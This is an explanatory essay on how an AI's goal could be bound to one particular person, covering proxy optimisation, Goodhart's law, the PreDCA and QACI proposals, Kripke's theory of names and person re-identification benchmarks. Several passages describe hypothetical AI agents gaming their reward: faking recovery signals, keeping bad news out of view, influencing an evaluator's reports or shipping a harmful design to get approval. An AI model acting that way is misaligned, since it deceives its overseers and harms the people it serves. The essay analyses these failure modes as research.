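Demski tentatively proposes having people evaluate the AI's hypotheses directly, for instance by classifying invented cases. One case might be that John recovers alone on an island, in a world where nobody labels anything. The intended rule counts this as success, but the labelling rule does not. To ask such questions, designers would need the AI to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a serious problem in itself. People's answers would also be new labels, which would exclude the rule about past records but would still all fit the rule "whatever people would say if asked".

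### Why optimisation matters

A recogniser can be right in nearly every ordinary case and still be a poor target for an agent, because the agent searches for cases that score highly rather than encountering them at random.

Suppose an agent could carry out any of a million plans, 100 of which would help John. The recogniser approves all 100, but it also approves 1,000 plans that make it report that John is well without helping him. It rejects the rest. It classifies 99.9% of the plans correctly, but only 100 of the 1,100 it approves would help John, so an agent that picks an approved plan at random helps him about 9% of the time.

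The result depends on how many misleading plans there are. With ten of them instead of 1,000, about 91% of the approved plans would be genuine. It also depends on how the agent chooses. If faking a blood test is easier than treating an illness, an agent that picks the easiest approved plan may choose a fake every time.

A more capable agent can do worse with the same recogniser. Suppose a weak agent can think of only 50 of the genuine plans and five of the misleading ones. About 91% of its approved plans are genuine, so its designers might conclude that the recogniser works. For a stronger agent that finds all 1,100 plans, the share is again 9%. *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026) uses the term "distributional leap" for a similar gap between the training domain and situations in which an AI could take over.

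Adding a second recogniser helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it rejects 99% of the misleading plans and none of the genuine ones, ten misleading plans remain and the share of genuine ones returns to about 91%. However, the agent will now search for plans that satisfy both recognisers, and a wider search may find more misleading ones that do.

Demski connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody optimises for it. He concludes that an approximate version of human values is almost never good enough as a target. Even with a perfect model of human judgement, the agent would find the options that look best to people, which may not be the best ones.

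Wentworth illustrates this with an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks the person to rank them. If the person gives a low rank to worlds whose news shows mass graves, the AI may learn to prefer worlds in which the killing stays out of the news. Similarly, an AI that learns from pictures of John might keep his bad days out of the pictures. The person could rank the AI's actions instead, but would then have to predict their effects, and the AI may be far better at that.

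Defining the goal on the world model should remove many of the misleading plans, including most of those that only affect a camera. The same arithmetic applies to any mistakes the classifier makes about states of the model, and no general argument determines how many of these there are. For recognisers that work from images, impersonation experiments give some idea of how easy such mistakes are to find.

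### Having a concept and being aimed at it

A capable AI will probably know whom people mean by "John Smith". In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader argued that this solves a large part of the problem, since designers can identify the right variables in the AI's model by describing them in English. On this view, designers must still make the AI care about those variables. The reader imagined talking with an alien at length and reaching a shared understanding of human happiness. The alien might still not care whether humans are happy.

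Wentworth agreed that an AI can have a concept without pursuing it, but he counted part of the task of getting the AI to pursue it as the pointers problem. Even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI's model, designers must know which one it is, or have some other way to refer to it when they train the AI. He imagined an AI trained to make him press a button, which he promises to press in return for a fusion generator design. The AI may understand exactly what he wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that he will notice only after pressing the button.

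The two failures need different remedies. Better evidence about John and Peter would help a system that confuses them, but not one that can tell them apart perfectly and is rewarded whenever John's wife reports that he is well. That system needs a different reward. Re-ID results are relevant to the first failure because they show how much information about identity a person's appearance contains. They provide almost no evidence about the second, since a re-ID system only ranks images and has no goals concerning the people in them.

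A commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* gives a more practical reason for optimism. When developers can only partly specify a task, they often get the best results by first training a system on a broader task that includes it, and then specialising. A model that predicts events in John's town would have to distinguish him from Peter at least some of the time, so a few examples might be enough to pick him out. This is a plausible account of how an AI could acquire the concept and how designers could locate it. But the examples used to specialise the system need labels, so it could still learn Demski's unwanted rule. The same exchange includes the worry that if developers select systems for performing well according to a human evaluator, then beyond some level of capability they will tend to select systems whose goal is to perform well by that evaluator's judgement.

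### When two models must share a variable

The most precise recent work concerns when one mind's latent variable must also be present in another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must fully account for the connection between the two observables. They prove that the first agent can guarantee that its variable is recoverable from the second agent's, whatever that is, exactly when its own variable meets two conditions:

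- **Mediation:** once the variable is known, neither observable gives any further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either observable is enough on its own to determine the variable.

Temperature is their standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about a distant one. Redundancy is necessary because the second agent can use either observable itself as its latent variable, so the first agent's variable must be recoverable from each.

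In John's case, the observables might be sightings of a man on Monday and on Friday, and the variable is which man he is. Redundancy then means that either sighting alone is enough to identify him, which is close to what re-ID tests measure. The theorem also allows for error. If the AI's latent variable fully explains the connection between the sightings, and each sighting leaves at most *ε* bits of uncertainty about who the man is, then the AI's variable leaves at most 2*ε* bits.

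Suppose the man is equally likely to be John or Peter, which is one bit of uncertainty. If each sighting identifies him with 99% confidence, *ε* is about 0.08 and at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty remain. At 90% confidence, *ε* is about 0.47 and up to 0.94 bits can remain, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Recognition accuracy therefore has some bearing on whether an AI's model must contain John. The AI's variable may also include other things that the sightings share, such as the coat he wore on both days, and designers would have to separate these from John.

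The guarantee covers only what information the AI's model contains and does not determine the AI's goals. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that the AI must connect its goals to its own representation of the thing people care about, and not only keep track of "quoted human concepts". For example, "what John's wife calls John's health" is a quoted concept, and an agent that pursued it would have a reason to influence what she says.

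It is also unclear how well the theory covers individuals. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises work on natural latents for relying on a handful of examples, and calls for a better account of the difference between a category, such as dogs, and one particular dog, Fido. A commenter on *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's annual account of his research, makes a similar complaint. Wentworth writes there that the theory explains much more about what information a model must pass around than about how the model represents it.

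Zarncke (2026), in *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, separates the question of whom values apply to from the rest of value learning, because an AI might lose track of those individuals when the way it represents the world changes. He found little research on this question, but says that differences in terminology or errors in his own classification could explain the gap.

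## The view that a person should be identified by history or channel, not by appearance

The phrase "the man who posed for these photographs" refers to John even if his brother Peter now looks more like the man in them. It identifies John by a past event. A password or a phone line would identify him by a channel he communicates through. Several alignment researchers have proposed identifying people in similar ways, and their proposals resemble one side of an older philosophical dispute about how names refer.

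### How a name reaches the person it names

According to the description theory of names, a speaker associates a name with a cluster of properties, and the name refers to whoever has most of them, with some counting more than others. Hibbard's specifications work much the same way. Saul Kripke argues in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970, that names usually do not refer this way.

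Many people know nothing about the logician Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man called Schmidt did the work and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript. Schmidt would then fit what most people believe about Gödel, but people who used the name "Gödel" would still be talking about Gödel and would have a false belief about him.

In Kripke's alternative, parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who pass the name on to others. Somebody who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman can refer to him without being able to tell him from other physicists, because a chain of communication leads back to Feynman. On this view, the actual chain determines whom the speaker refers to, even if the speaker misremembers it. Suppose a speaker learned the name "Cicero" from people discussing the Roman orator, but wrongly remembers learning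 it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. Kripke holds that the speaker still refers to the orator.

The equivalent for John Smith is a file whose origin matters more than its contents. If a nurse created the file while John sat in front of her, it is John's file even if somebody later puts Peter's photograph in it. An agent that identified people by history would treat the photograph as a mistake, while an agent that looked for the best match might take it as a reason to care for Peter. The first agent could be wrong about where the file came from, but it would have a reason to check old records and ask witnesses, because they would provide evidence about whom its goal concerns.

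Kripke offers a better picture of reference but not a complete theory, and he gives examples in which a causal chain is not enough. If somebody hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark, a causal chain connects the name to the emperor, but the name now refers to the aardvark. Kripke therefore requires that people who learn a name intend to use it for the same individual as the person they heard it from. Engineers cannot take this intention for granted in an AI, because they are still trying to make its goal concern the individual its designers mean. In *The Links of Causal Chains*, Kamp (2022) says that philosophers have known the causal theory for more than half a century, but that serious investigation of such mechanisms has mostly begun only in recent years.

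In a footnote, Kripke credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with the point that a complete theory of reference would itself supply a description, namely "whoever meets the theory's conditions". Designers who prefer history to appearance therefore still have to write a specification, which would describe how John is connected to other things instead of what he is like.

### Why a perfect description could still fail

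P. F. Strawson argued in *Individuals* (1959) that a general description, however detailed, can't guarantee that it picks out only one individual. If a distant region of the universe exactly duplicated ours, it would contain a man with John's face, name, address and medical history, and every general description true of John would also be true of him.

*Transcendental response* (2022), a course handout on the book, illustrates this with the composer Gustav Mahler. A listener who knows him only as the author of the Sixth Symphony and the husband of Alma Mahler cannot rule out a second man, elsewhere in the universe, who fits the same descriptions. Thinking of him as "the author of that music now playing" ties him to something present, so the description picks him out even if he has a duplicate elsewhere. Strawson's solution is that all individuals have a place in a single framework of space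 and time, and that successful descriptions depend on being able to point to something in it.

An AI can also refer to a person through its own sensors and inputs, which are in a particular place. "The man who typed this message" would pick out John even if the universe contained a duplicate of him. The duplicate's surroundings would presumably include a duplicate AI, whose goal would concern the duplicate John typing to it.

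However, pointing does not remove the need for description. In an example from the handout, the music now playing is somebody else's garbled version of the symphony, and the listener could be referring to Mahler or to the other composer. If John's wife types a message that he dictates, "the person behind this message" could likewise mean either of them.

An AI might consider it possible that its world is a simulation, or that somebody will build simulations of John, even though nobody expects to find a duplicate Earth. It would then have to decide which of several similar people its goal concerns, and it might not be able to tell them apart from its observations. The researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Tamsin Leake both designed their proposals with such cases in mind.

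### Following one object through time

Wentworth's *Pointing to a Flower* is the proposal most like naming a baby and then keeping track of him. Wentworth imagines a garden simulated down to the molecules. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must keep track of that flower while it moves, grows, wilts and replaces most of its molecules, even if similar flowers surround it.

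Simple rules fail. Following the original molecules fails because the flower replaces them, and looking for whatever resembles the original picture fails because the flower may wilt while its neighbour does not. Wentworth suggests looking at information instead:

1. The program considers possible boundaries through space and time that match the user's boundary at the start.
2. For each one, it works out how much information about the inside is needed to account for everything the inside has in common with things far away.
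3. It chooses a boundary for which this amount is at a local minimum, meaning that small changes to the boundary would increase it.

This should work because a flower's internal structure persists but is mostly invisible from a distance. Suppose the flower's outward appearance takes 50 bits to summarise and the lasting arrangement of its cells takes 1,000. If the boundary follows the flower, the summary needs only 50 bits. If the boundary drifts away from the flower, the flower is inside it at the start and outside it later. The early arrangement of cells then predicts something far away, so the summary needs about 1,050 bits.

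The designers might draw the boundary around John while he was lying in a hospital bed. If the boundary later moved to Peter, it would leave out John's scars, teeth and arteries, and would therefore need a longer summary. The method relies on John's internal structure persisting, not on his looks, so the brothers' resemblance doesn't matter. It picks out one individual and, unlike a role, keeps picking him out whatever he does. The program doesn't need a description of his arteries, only the assumption that they will be much the same tomorrow.

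Wentworth says the idea is not yet formal, and proposes testing it on a wave, which moves and changes its particles but is easier to simulate. One known loophole is a contorted boundary that follows every particle the flower has touched, which he would close by penalising complicated boundaries. A commenter asked what would make the program track the flower, as the user intended, rather than one of its petals. Wentworth replied that the initial boundary determines this, because a petal is also an object but would need a different initial boundary. Somebody therefore still has to draw the initial boundary in the right place, which is much easier in a simulation that engineers built than in a model that an AI has learned.

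### The agent that came before the AI

Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), needs no boundary. It relies on the fact that the people an AI should help existed before the AI did and could have prevented it from existing. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI takes these steps:

1. It works out which programs the universe is running, counting a human mind as a program, and which of them are agents with goals.
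2. It looks for precursors. An agent is a precursor if it could have behaved in some way that would have stopped the AI's code from ever running.
3. It discards the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Such a precursor probably means that the hypothesis describes a simulation run by somebody who wants to manipulate the AI.
4. It decides which of the remaining precursors are human, and pursues a combination of their goals.

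A great many people have the role of precursor. The engineer who pressed the start button is one, and so is the engineer's mother, who could have decided not to have children. If John Smith is a retired baker who had no influence on the project, he is not a precursor, and the AI has no direct reason to care about his health.

Kosoy therefore singles out the user as, roughly, the precursor closest to the AI in cause and effect, someone whom the AI's actions reach quickly and whose actions quickly reach the AI. Kosoy measures this closeness by the information that one agent's actions share with another's observations. If the AI displays 1,000 bits of text, and John reads all of it while his wife glimpses 300 bits over his shoulder, John is the better candidate. If John is blind and his wife reads the screen to him, she may be the better candidate, although John is the one asking for help. "The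 closest precursor" will usually describe one person, but it describes a role that another person at the keyboard would have filled.

Using precursors has the advantage that the AI can't choose them. An agent told to serve whoever is using it might create a new user who is easy to satisfy, but nobody it creates could have prevented it from existing. For the same reason, if the AI altered John's mind, the precursor would still be John as he was before.

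*Finding Goals in the World Model* adapts PreDCA for an AI with a neural-network model of the world. It replaces the search for precursors with a more direct method. A single human, the operator, is the person whose preferences count. One program searches the world model for agents, and an "operator recognition" program estimates which policy the operator is following. A third program estimates the operator's utility function *U* from this policy. In one version of the formula,

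*P*(*U*) ∝ 2^(−*K*(*U*)) × 2^*g*

*K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*. *g* measures how well the operator pursues *U*, and equals −log₂ of the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well. Suppose one candidate for *U* takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the operator, so *g* is 10. Another candidate takes 25 bits and has a *g* of 18. The second is eight times as probable, because its *g* is 8 higher and its description is only 5 bits longer.

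The formula infers what someone wants but doesn't identify who that person is. If the recognition program supplies Peter's policy instead of the intended person's, the formula will infer Peter's preferences with the same confidence. The proposal is meant to serve one individual but relies on a classifier to find him, so it still faces the difficulties of recognition. The search may also turn up chess programs, thermometers or evolution, all of which can look like agents with simple goals. According to the proposal, PreDCA's requirement that the agent must have caused the AI would leave the classifier with less to do.

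### A block of data as an anchor

Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) identifies a person by an event that nothing else is likely to match. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a long block of random data, the "question", and a person receives it and eventually saves an answer. *QACI* describes such data as acting like "coordinates" or "pointers" around things in the physical world. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had contained a real request, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions.

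The AI first has to find the question, which is a block of data, in its model of the world. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* defines a search for pairs of programs that do this. One program splits a state of the world into the block and everything else, and the other puts the state back together with a different block in its place. Simple and fast programs get more weight. The result is a set of weighted guesses, such as a 40% chance that the block is in one place and a 25% chance that it is in another.

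A random block of 1,000 bits has a 1 in 2^1000 chance of matching another independent block, so the serious concern is deliberate copying rather than coincidence. Leake worries that the AI, or some distant civilisation, could fill its surroundings with fake questions and answers that are easier to find than the real ones. To guard against this, the AI looks for the first instance of itself and accepts only questions that came earlier, and the search favours the closest matching moments. Leake and Persson also attach a signature to each answer. The signature must be feasible for people to compute but infeasible for the AI to compute by any method, which is demanding if the AI is very capable.

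QACI identifies one particular episode and, if only one person was in the room, that person. It does not need to track the person afterwards because the AI's goal concerns only the answer. A goal about John's health would require tracking him. The block could establish that John was the man at the desk on Monday, but the AI would still have to work out which patient he is on Friday.

PreDCA and QACI both depend on what would have happened if something had been different, which is hard to define. *Why are counterfactuals elusive?* gives the example of adding a cloud to the sky, and points out that the physical change is often under-determined, particularly for messier human concepts. In QACI, replacing the data on a disk leaves open whether the person also remembers the old data, so Leake and Persson give more weight to altered worlds that share more of their past with the real one. In PreDCA,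 a hypothesis may imply that a certain engineer built the AI, so supposing that she didn't build it contradicts the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests using less specific versions of the hypothesis. A mistake in defining the counterfactual could make PreDCA overlook a precursor, whereas QACI might find the right person but misjudge what that person would have answered.

### Whoever holds the channel

Password systems are an everyday application of this view. A clerk checks John's passport once and gives him a password, and afterwards the system treats whoever enters the password as John. This enrolment resembles Kripke's naming ceremony, and each login is another link in the chain. But each link depends on possession of the password, not on anyone's intention to keep referring to John. If Peter steals the password, an unbroken causal chain still leads from his login back to John's enrolment.

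How much a stolen password matters depends on the password's role in the goal. Kripke distinguishes using a description to fix what a name refers to from using it to give the name's meaning. People once used a metal bar to fix the length of a metre, but if somebody had stretched the bar, it would have become longer than a metre. Similarly, "the man who received this password at noon on 3 March" can fix John as the person the goal concerns, and the goal still concerns John after Peter steals the password. If the goal instead concerns whoever holds the password now, the theft makes Peter the person the AI should keep healthy.

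A goal that refers to whoever currently holds the password creates a bad incentive as well as a security risk. An agent that scores well when the holder is healthy could raise its score by giving the password to someone healthier. Fixing the reference at enrolment removes this incentive, because the agent cannot change who stood at the clerk's desk. But the agent must then keep track of John without relying on the password alone.

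AI developers mostly identify people by role. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, the models take instructions from Anthropic, operators (who build products with the model) and users. Whether somebody is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user, and by default gives no authority to instructions inside quoted text or tool output. If John hands his laptop to Peter mid-conversation, Peter becomes the user. This is a sensible way to decide whose requests to answer, and the model doesn't have to recognise anyone. But it gives the model no way to know that John and Peter are different people, which a goal about John would require.

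Hibbard's surrogate agents, one for each person, combine a channel with a list of individuals. The designers compile the list explicitly, so it can specify who should be on each channel. The channel also helps bind each person to their representation in the model, because the second-stage agent can talk to the modelled people through the same inputs and outputs that the surrogates used with the real ones. It could send a message on John's channel inside the model and treat whoever replies as John, without first knowing which part of the model represents him. But if John and Peter had swapped surrogates during learning, the modelled Peter would reply.

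Some designs do not need to know who anyone is. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that tries to keep people able to achieve a wide range of possible goals, and that forms no beliefs about their actual goals. The power of person *h* in state *s* is

*W**h*(*s*) = log₂ Σ*g* *V**h*(*s*, *g*)^*ζ*

Here *V**h*(*s*, *g*) is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if they had it, and *ζ* is greater than 1, so that reliable options count for more. With *ζ* = 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power, while a person who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

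The AI ignores names when it adds up these values. It stores no preferences, so it cannot be misled by swapping those of two people. It does make assumptions about how rational each person is, and it could mix those up. It still has to start with the right set of humans, since a person missing from the set gets no protection. It also cannot express the goal that John Smith in particular should be healthy.

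### Finding the chain in a learned model

A causal specification has a clear advantage over a photograph because engineers can fix one end of the causal chain before the AI learns anything. They cannot know beforehand which part of a learned model will represent John, but they know which wire carries his messages because they connected it.

The AI has to find the rest of the chain in its model. John's message passes through his brain, his fingers, a keyboard and a network before it reaches the AI. All of these are causes of the message, so "the cause of this message" could refer to the keyboard as easily as to John. PreDCA avoids this by looking for agents, which should exclude keyboards. But if John asks an AI assistant to write and send the message for him, the assistant is the closest agent, and PreDCA needs a further rule about humans to identify John.

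Looking for agents requires a method for finding them. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, includes a mathematical operation that determines which programs are running in the universe under a given hypothesis. In principle, this solves the problem for hypotheses stated in the right form. For a neural network, *Finding Goals in the World Model* says it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in the model. One of its contributors later said the key difficulty of the approach was finding agents in the model and replacing them with hypothetical alternatives.

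A commenter suggested that if researchers had tools for finding a model's representations of agents, they could see which one becomes active when the AI talks to the operator or watches footage of him, and choose that one. This is attractive because it identifies the person through the channel and needs no description. Researchers would probably need to compare several occasions, since talking to the operator may also activate representations of his wife, his doctor and the person he is complaining about. The commenter also raised the possibility that a superintelligent AI would stop representing the operator as an agent at all, in which case the tools might fail.

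The AI might also have two representations of John without knowing that both are of the same man. Kripke discusses the planet Venus, which people named "Hesperus" when they saw it in the evening and "Phosphorus" when they saw it in the morning. Both names referred to Venus all along, but somebody had to discover this by observation. An AI that knows John both as a voice on the phone and as a patient in a hospital would have to make the same kind of discovery. Until it did, it might follow John's instructions over the phone while neglecting him in the hospital.

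### When observation stops

Wentworth's program has data on every molecule in the garden at every moment, so it can track the flower continuously. An AI in the real world observes John at breakfast and again in the evening, and has to infer what happened in between.

*The middle distance* (2019) discusses systems that stay coordinated with something while out of contact with it. One is an imaginary "super-sunflower" that keeps turning with the sun after losing contact with it. Another is a computer's file cache, which keeps a copy of data that may change elsewhere. The copy is useful because it is quicker to reach than the original, but keeping the two identical at all times would remove this benefit. A separate representation will therefore drift somewhat from what it represents, and the system has to reconcile the two when contact resumes.

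For the super-sunflower, reconciling is easy because the sun's path is predictable and there is only one sun. John is less predictable and could be confused with many other people. Suppose John and Peter go into a building in similar coats, and an hour later two men in similar coats come out by different doors. If the AI has no other evidence, each man is equally likely to be John. If one of them has a limp that is four times as likely in John as in Peter, and the AI can't see how the other walks, the probability that the limping man is John rises to 80%. Each man still has a definite history, but the AI can recover it only by comparing how the men look and move before and after the gap.

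Errors also accumulate if nothing corrects them. A tracker that picks the right man after 99% of gaps has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 gaps without a mistake (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). After a mistake, it may follow Peter as smoothly as it followed John. New contact through a channel can correct the mistake, for instance if John logs in or answers a question only he could answer, but the correction is only as reliable as the channel.

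Identifying John by his history therefore better answers the question of whom the goal concerns, but the agent still has to recognise him. Researchers developed re-identification to match people across gaps between cameras, so its error rates bear on this view as well as on Hibbard's. They matter less to an agent that treats each match as evidence about John's history than to one that accepts the best match after each gap and discards the alternatives, because the first agent can use later evidence to correct a wrong match.

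## How well recognition holds in new places and after a change of clothes

Suppose designers confirm that an AI correctly picks out John Smith in his home town in winter, and he then moves to another city and buys summer clothes. Hibbard's view requires the original description to still match him. An agent that identifies John by his history faces a similar problem after losing sight of him, because he may reappear in front of an unfamiliar camera in a different coat. Re-ID researchers have measured how each change affects recognition, and a few of their results cover both changes together.

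### How a network learns places and clothes instead of people

Training rewards a network for telling apart the people in the training set, regardless of whether it uses their faces or something else in the images. If John wears a red coat in all his training images and nobody else does, the coat distinguishes him as well as his face would, and it is easier to detect in a small, blurred crop. If he is the only one who walks past a certain shop window, the network can use the window to identify him too.

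Kim, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SapiensID*, saw a version of this in a network they trained on many datasets at once. The network learned, for each dataset, how much weight to give each part of the body. It gave more weight to clothing in datasets where people kept the same clothes, and to the upper torso in datasets where they changed. Relying on clothing made sense for the first kind of dataset, since clothes are good evidence of who somebody is until that person changes them.

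The way a network normalises its values can affect how much it relies on lighting and background. Normalisation repeatedly rescales the numbers passing through the network, replacing each value *x* with (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* is a mean and *σ* a standard deviation. Batch normalisation computes these from a whole batch of images, and instance normalisation from each image alone. According to Lee and colleagues, batch normalisation tends to preserve the lighting and background typical of a dataset, so the network can come to depend on them. Instance normalisation removes much of this information, but sometimes also removes what distinguishes one person from another.

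For example, suppose three patches have brightness 60, 80 and 100 in one image, and 30, 40 and 50 in a second. Instance normalisation turns both sets into about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. That helps if both images show John and the second camera had less light, but does harm if the second image shows Peter, whose coat is darker than John's. It is impossible to tell which is the case from the brightness values alone, so many methods mix the two kinds of normalisation in a fixed or learned proportion.

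### From one set of cameras to another

Balasubramanian compared 11 models on nine datasets. CLIP-ReID performed best overall. It builds on CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, by training it further on labelled images of people. These images came from MSMT17, a dataset of 4,101 people filmed by 15 cameras, indoors and outdoors and in different weather.

| Test dataset | Setting | CLIP-ReID's mAP |
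|---|---|---|
| MSMT17 | the cameras it trained on | 66.2 |
| DukeMTMC-reID | university campus | 58.3 |
| Market-1501 | university campus | 50.6 |
| PKU-ReID | university campus | 43.7 |
| CUHK03 | university campus | 39.8 |
| GRID | underground station | 38.6 |
| LaST | varied everyday scenes | 16.3 |
| IUSReID | heavy occlusion, unusual viewpoints | 13.9 |
| CelebReID | press and street photographs | 7.9 |

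The model keeps much of its accuracy on other surveillance footage and loses most of it elsewhere. These scores do not isolate the effect of a new place, because some of the tests would be harder for any model, and people in LaST and CelebReID also change their clothes.

The results that Kim and colleagues collected include a cleaner comparison. The network SOLIDER was first trained on about four million images of people. Its developers then trained one copy on Market-1501 and another on MSMT17, and each copy was tested on both datasets.

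| Trained on | mAP on Market-1501 | mAP on MSMT17 |
|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | 94.0 | 22.8 |
| MSMT17 | 73.2 | 78.0 |

Within each column the test is the same, so its difficulty cannot explain the difference. Training in a different place from the test lowers the score by 21 points on Market-1501 and 55 on MSMT17. The drop is probably smaller on Market-1501 because MSMT17's cameras cover more kinds of scene, including some that resemble a campus. A binding is therefore more likely to survive a move from varied surroundings to simple ones than the reverse.

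Two of Balasubramanian's conclusions do not match the scores. The first concerns OSNet, a small network that supposedly also trained on MSMT17. It almost certainly trained on Market-1501 instead, because it scores 83.6 there and only 3.4 on MSMT17, and Balasubramanian's own discussion treats it as over-specialised to Market-1501. If so, OSNet is a second, worse example of the same failure, since it also falls to 19.6 on DukeMTMC-reID and 5.9 on CUHK03.

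Balasubramanian's second conclusion is that models trained on images and captions are surprisingly robust in new settings. The best of them, SigLIP2, had no re-ID training and scores about 6 on Market-1501. It looks robust partly because Balasubramanian divides each score by the model's score on MSMT17. SigLIP2 scores only 5.6 there, so its 14.2 on CelebReID counts as retaining about 250% of its performance. Balasubramanian also writes that SigLIP2 beats the specialist re-ID models on LaST, but its best score is 14.0, while CLIP-ReID, one of those specialists, scores 16.3.

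SigLIP2 beats CLIP-ReID on CelebReID, with a best score of 15.3 against 7.9. Balasubramanian attributes this to SigLIP2's web training data, which probably included the same celebrities. If so, the result shows that a model can recognise people from its training data in unfamiliar photographs. This would help with a goal about a film star, but would help little with a goal about someone who isn't famous.

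### Training in more places

Designers could train a network on footage from several places, hoping it learns what those places have in common. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from adapting a network to one new place using footage collected there. A goal about John needs a network that can recognize him in places it wasn't trained on, because nobody knows in advance where he will go.

The training datasets have no people in common. One group appears on a campus and another in a station, but nobody appears in both. The network therefore gets no direct example of what changes and what stays the same when a person moves from one place to the other.

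Iqbal, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *AIDA-ReID*, create such examples artificially. They take the internal features *f*ₐ of an image from one dataset and give them the mean and spread of features from another:

*f̃* = *σ*_b (*f*ₐ − *μ*ₐ)/*σ*ₐ + *μ*_b

Here *μ*ₐ and *σ*ₐ are the mean and standard deviation of the original features, and *μ*_b and *σ*_b are those of the other dataset. In the brightness example, this would turn 60, 80 and 100 into 30, 40 and 50, as if the dimmer camera had taken the first picture. Training then penalises the network if this change moves the person's embedding. The full method mixes statistics from all the training datasets and adjusts how strongly it mixes them as training proceeds.

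The network was tested on datasets it was not trained on. It scores 76.8 mAP on Market-1501 after training on DukeMTMC-reID and MSMT17, and 39.9 on MSMT17 after training on Market-1501 and DukeMTMC-reID. SOLIDER scores 94.0 and 78.0 respectively when trained on the same dataset it is tested on. The differences give a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost on a new dataset, although SOLIDER is a different network.

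The results from Iqbal and colleagues need some caution. They give 64.3 mAP on DukeMTMC-reID in one place and 62.3 in another. They credit the component that adjusts the mixing with a further gain, but a version without it scores higher on all three tests they used to compare components, such as 78.6 against 76.8 on Market-1501. The older method they built on scores 73.9 in their training set-up but 58.8 in their comparison with published work, which suggests that much of the advantage over other methods comes from the set-up rather than the new technique.

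They also report 86.4 mAP on Market-1501 after the network adapts itself using unlabelled images, but Market-1501 was among the labelled datasets in the first stage of training, so this result doesn't test recognition in a new place. Their other results still support the modest claim that varied training helps, though MSMT17 is a clear case where it is not enough.

### The same people in other clothes

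PRCC is a benchmark of 221 people filmed by three cameras. *MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) lists seven methods, including its own, that reach 100% Rank-1 on PRCC when people wear the same clothes in the query and the gallery, which means they rank the right person first for every query. When the clothes differ, the same methods rank the right person first for between 55.2% and 74.5% of queries.

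A network could get the perfect scores in the first set of results by recognizing people's bodies, their clothes or both. Only the second test distinguishes these possibilities, so a designer who saw only the first results would prematurely conclude that the problem was solved.

MINER is a way of choosing training examples that make clothes a poor guide. It works in four steps:

1. The program picks a person at random and then picks others for the same batch, favouring those whose average embeddings are most similar to that person's.
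2. For each person, it picks two outfits from two different cameras, favouring pairs that look least alike.
3. It trains the network to bring together the images of one person in both outfits and to push apart the images of different people.
4. It adjusts how many people and how many images of each go into a batch, according to which of the two the training signal varies more between.

If John and Peter were in the training set, they would often appear in the same batch, with John in a suit in one image and a tracksuit in another. A network that relied on clothes would do badly on such a batch.

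Nir and colleagues separately tested two kinds of hard training example, lookalikes and dissimilar outfits worn by the same person. On PRCC, choosing both people and outfits at random gave 67.1% Rank-1 accuracy. Favouring dissimilar outfits raised this only to 67.5%, while favouring lookalikes raised it to 72.0%, and doing both raised it to 73.6%. On this dataset, the network seems to have gained more from learning to tell similar people apart than from extra practice with each person's changes of clothes. On Celeb-reID-light, a smaller set of celebrity photographs, dissimilar outfits helped more than lookalikes did. The method needs outfit labels and at least two outfits per person.

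### Why the leader on one benchmark falls behind on another

LTCC is another clothes-changing benchmark, and the best results on it are much lower. MINER appears twice here because its developers applied it to two starting networks. Of the other methods in their comparison, Ortho does best on PRCC, but they did not include SapiensID, the network that Kim and colleagues trained. All the figures are for changed clothes.

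| Method | PRCC Rank-1 | PRCC mAP | LTCC Rank-1 | LTCC mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINER (from DIFFER) | 73.9 | 69.7 | 60.9 | 33.3 |
| MINER (from EVA-CLIP) | 74.5 | 70.0 | 60.2 | 34.4 |
| Ortho | 74.4 | 70.2 | 56.1 | 30.2 |
| SapiensID | 78.8 | 72.6 | 42.4 | 17.8 |

SapiensID is ahead on PRCC, but on LTCC its mAP is about half of MINER's. Differences between the images explain part of this. *CCPA* (2024) describes PRCC as mostly frontal views in good light, with two to five outfits per person. LTCC has 12 camera views, with large changes in viewpoint and lighting and people who are partly hidden.

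Faces are therefore much easier to see in PRCC. Kim and colleagues measured how much SapiensID depends on them by erasing its features for every part of the body and restoring them one part at a time. With only the nose, eyes and mouth restored, it reached 73.4% Rank-1 on PRCC, close to its full score. On LTCC the same features gave 38.0%. (The network mixes information from across the image before it separates the parts, so the "nose" features may contain some information about the rest of the body.)

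Facial features account for about nine-tenths of SapiensID's mAP on PRCC but only two-thirds on LTCC. Plausibly, the system often finds one LTCC image in which John's face is visible, which is enough for Rank-1, but misses those taken from behind or far away. If so, an agent responsible for his health would recognise him only now and then.

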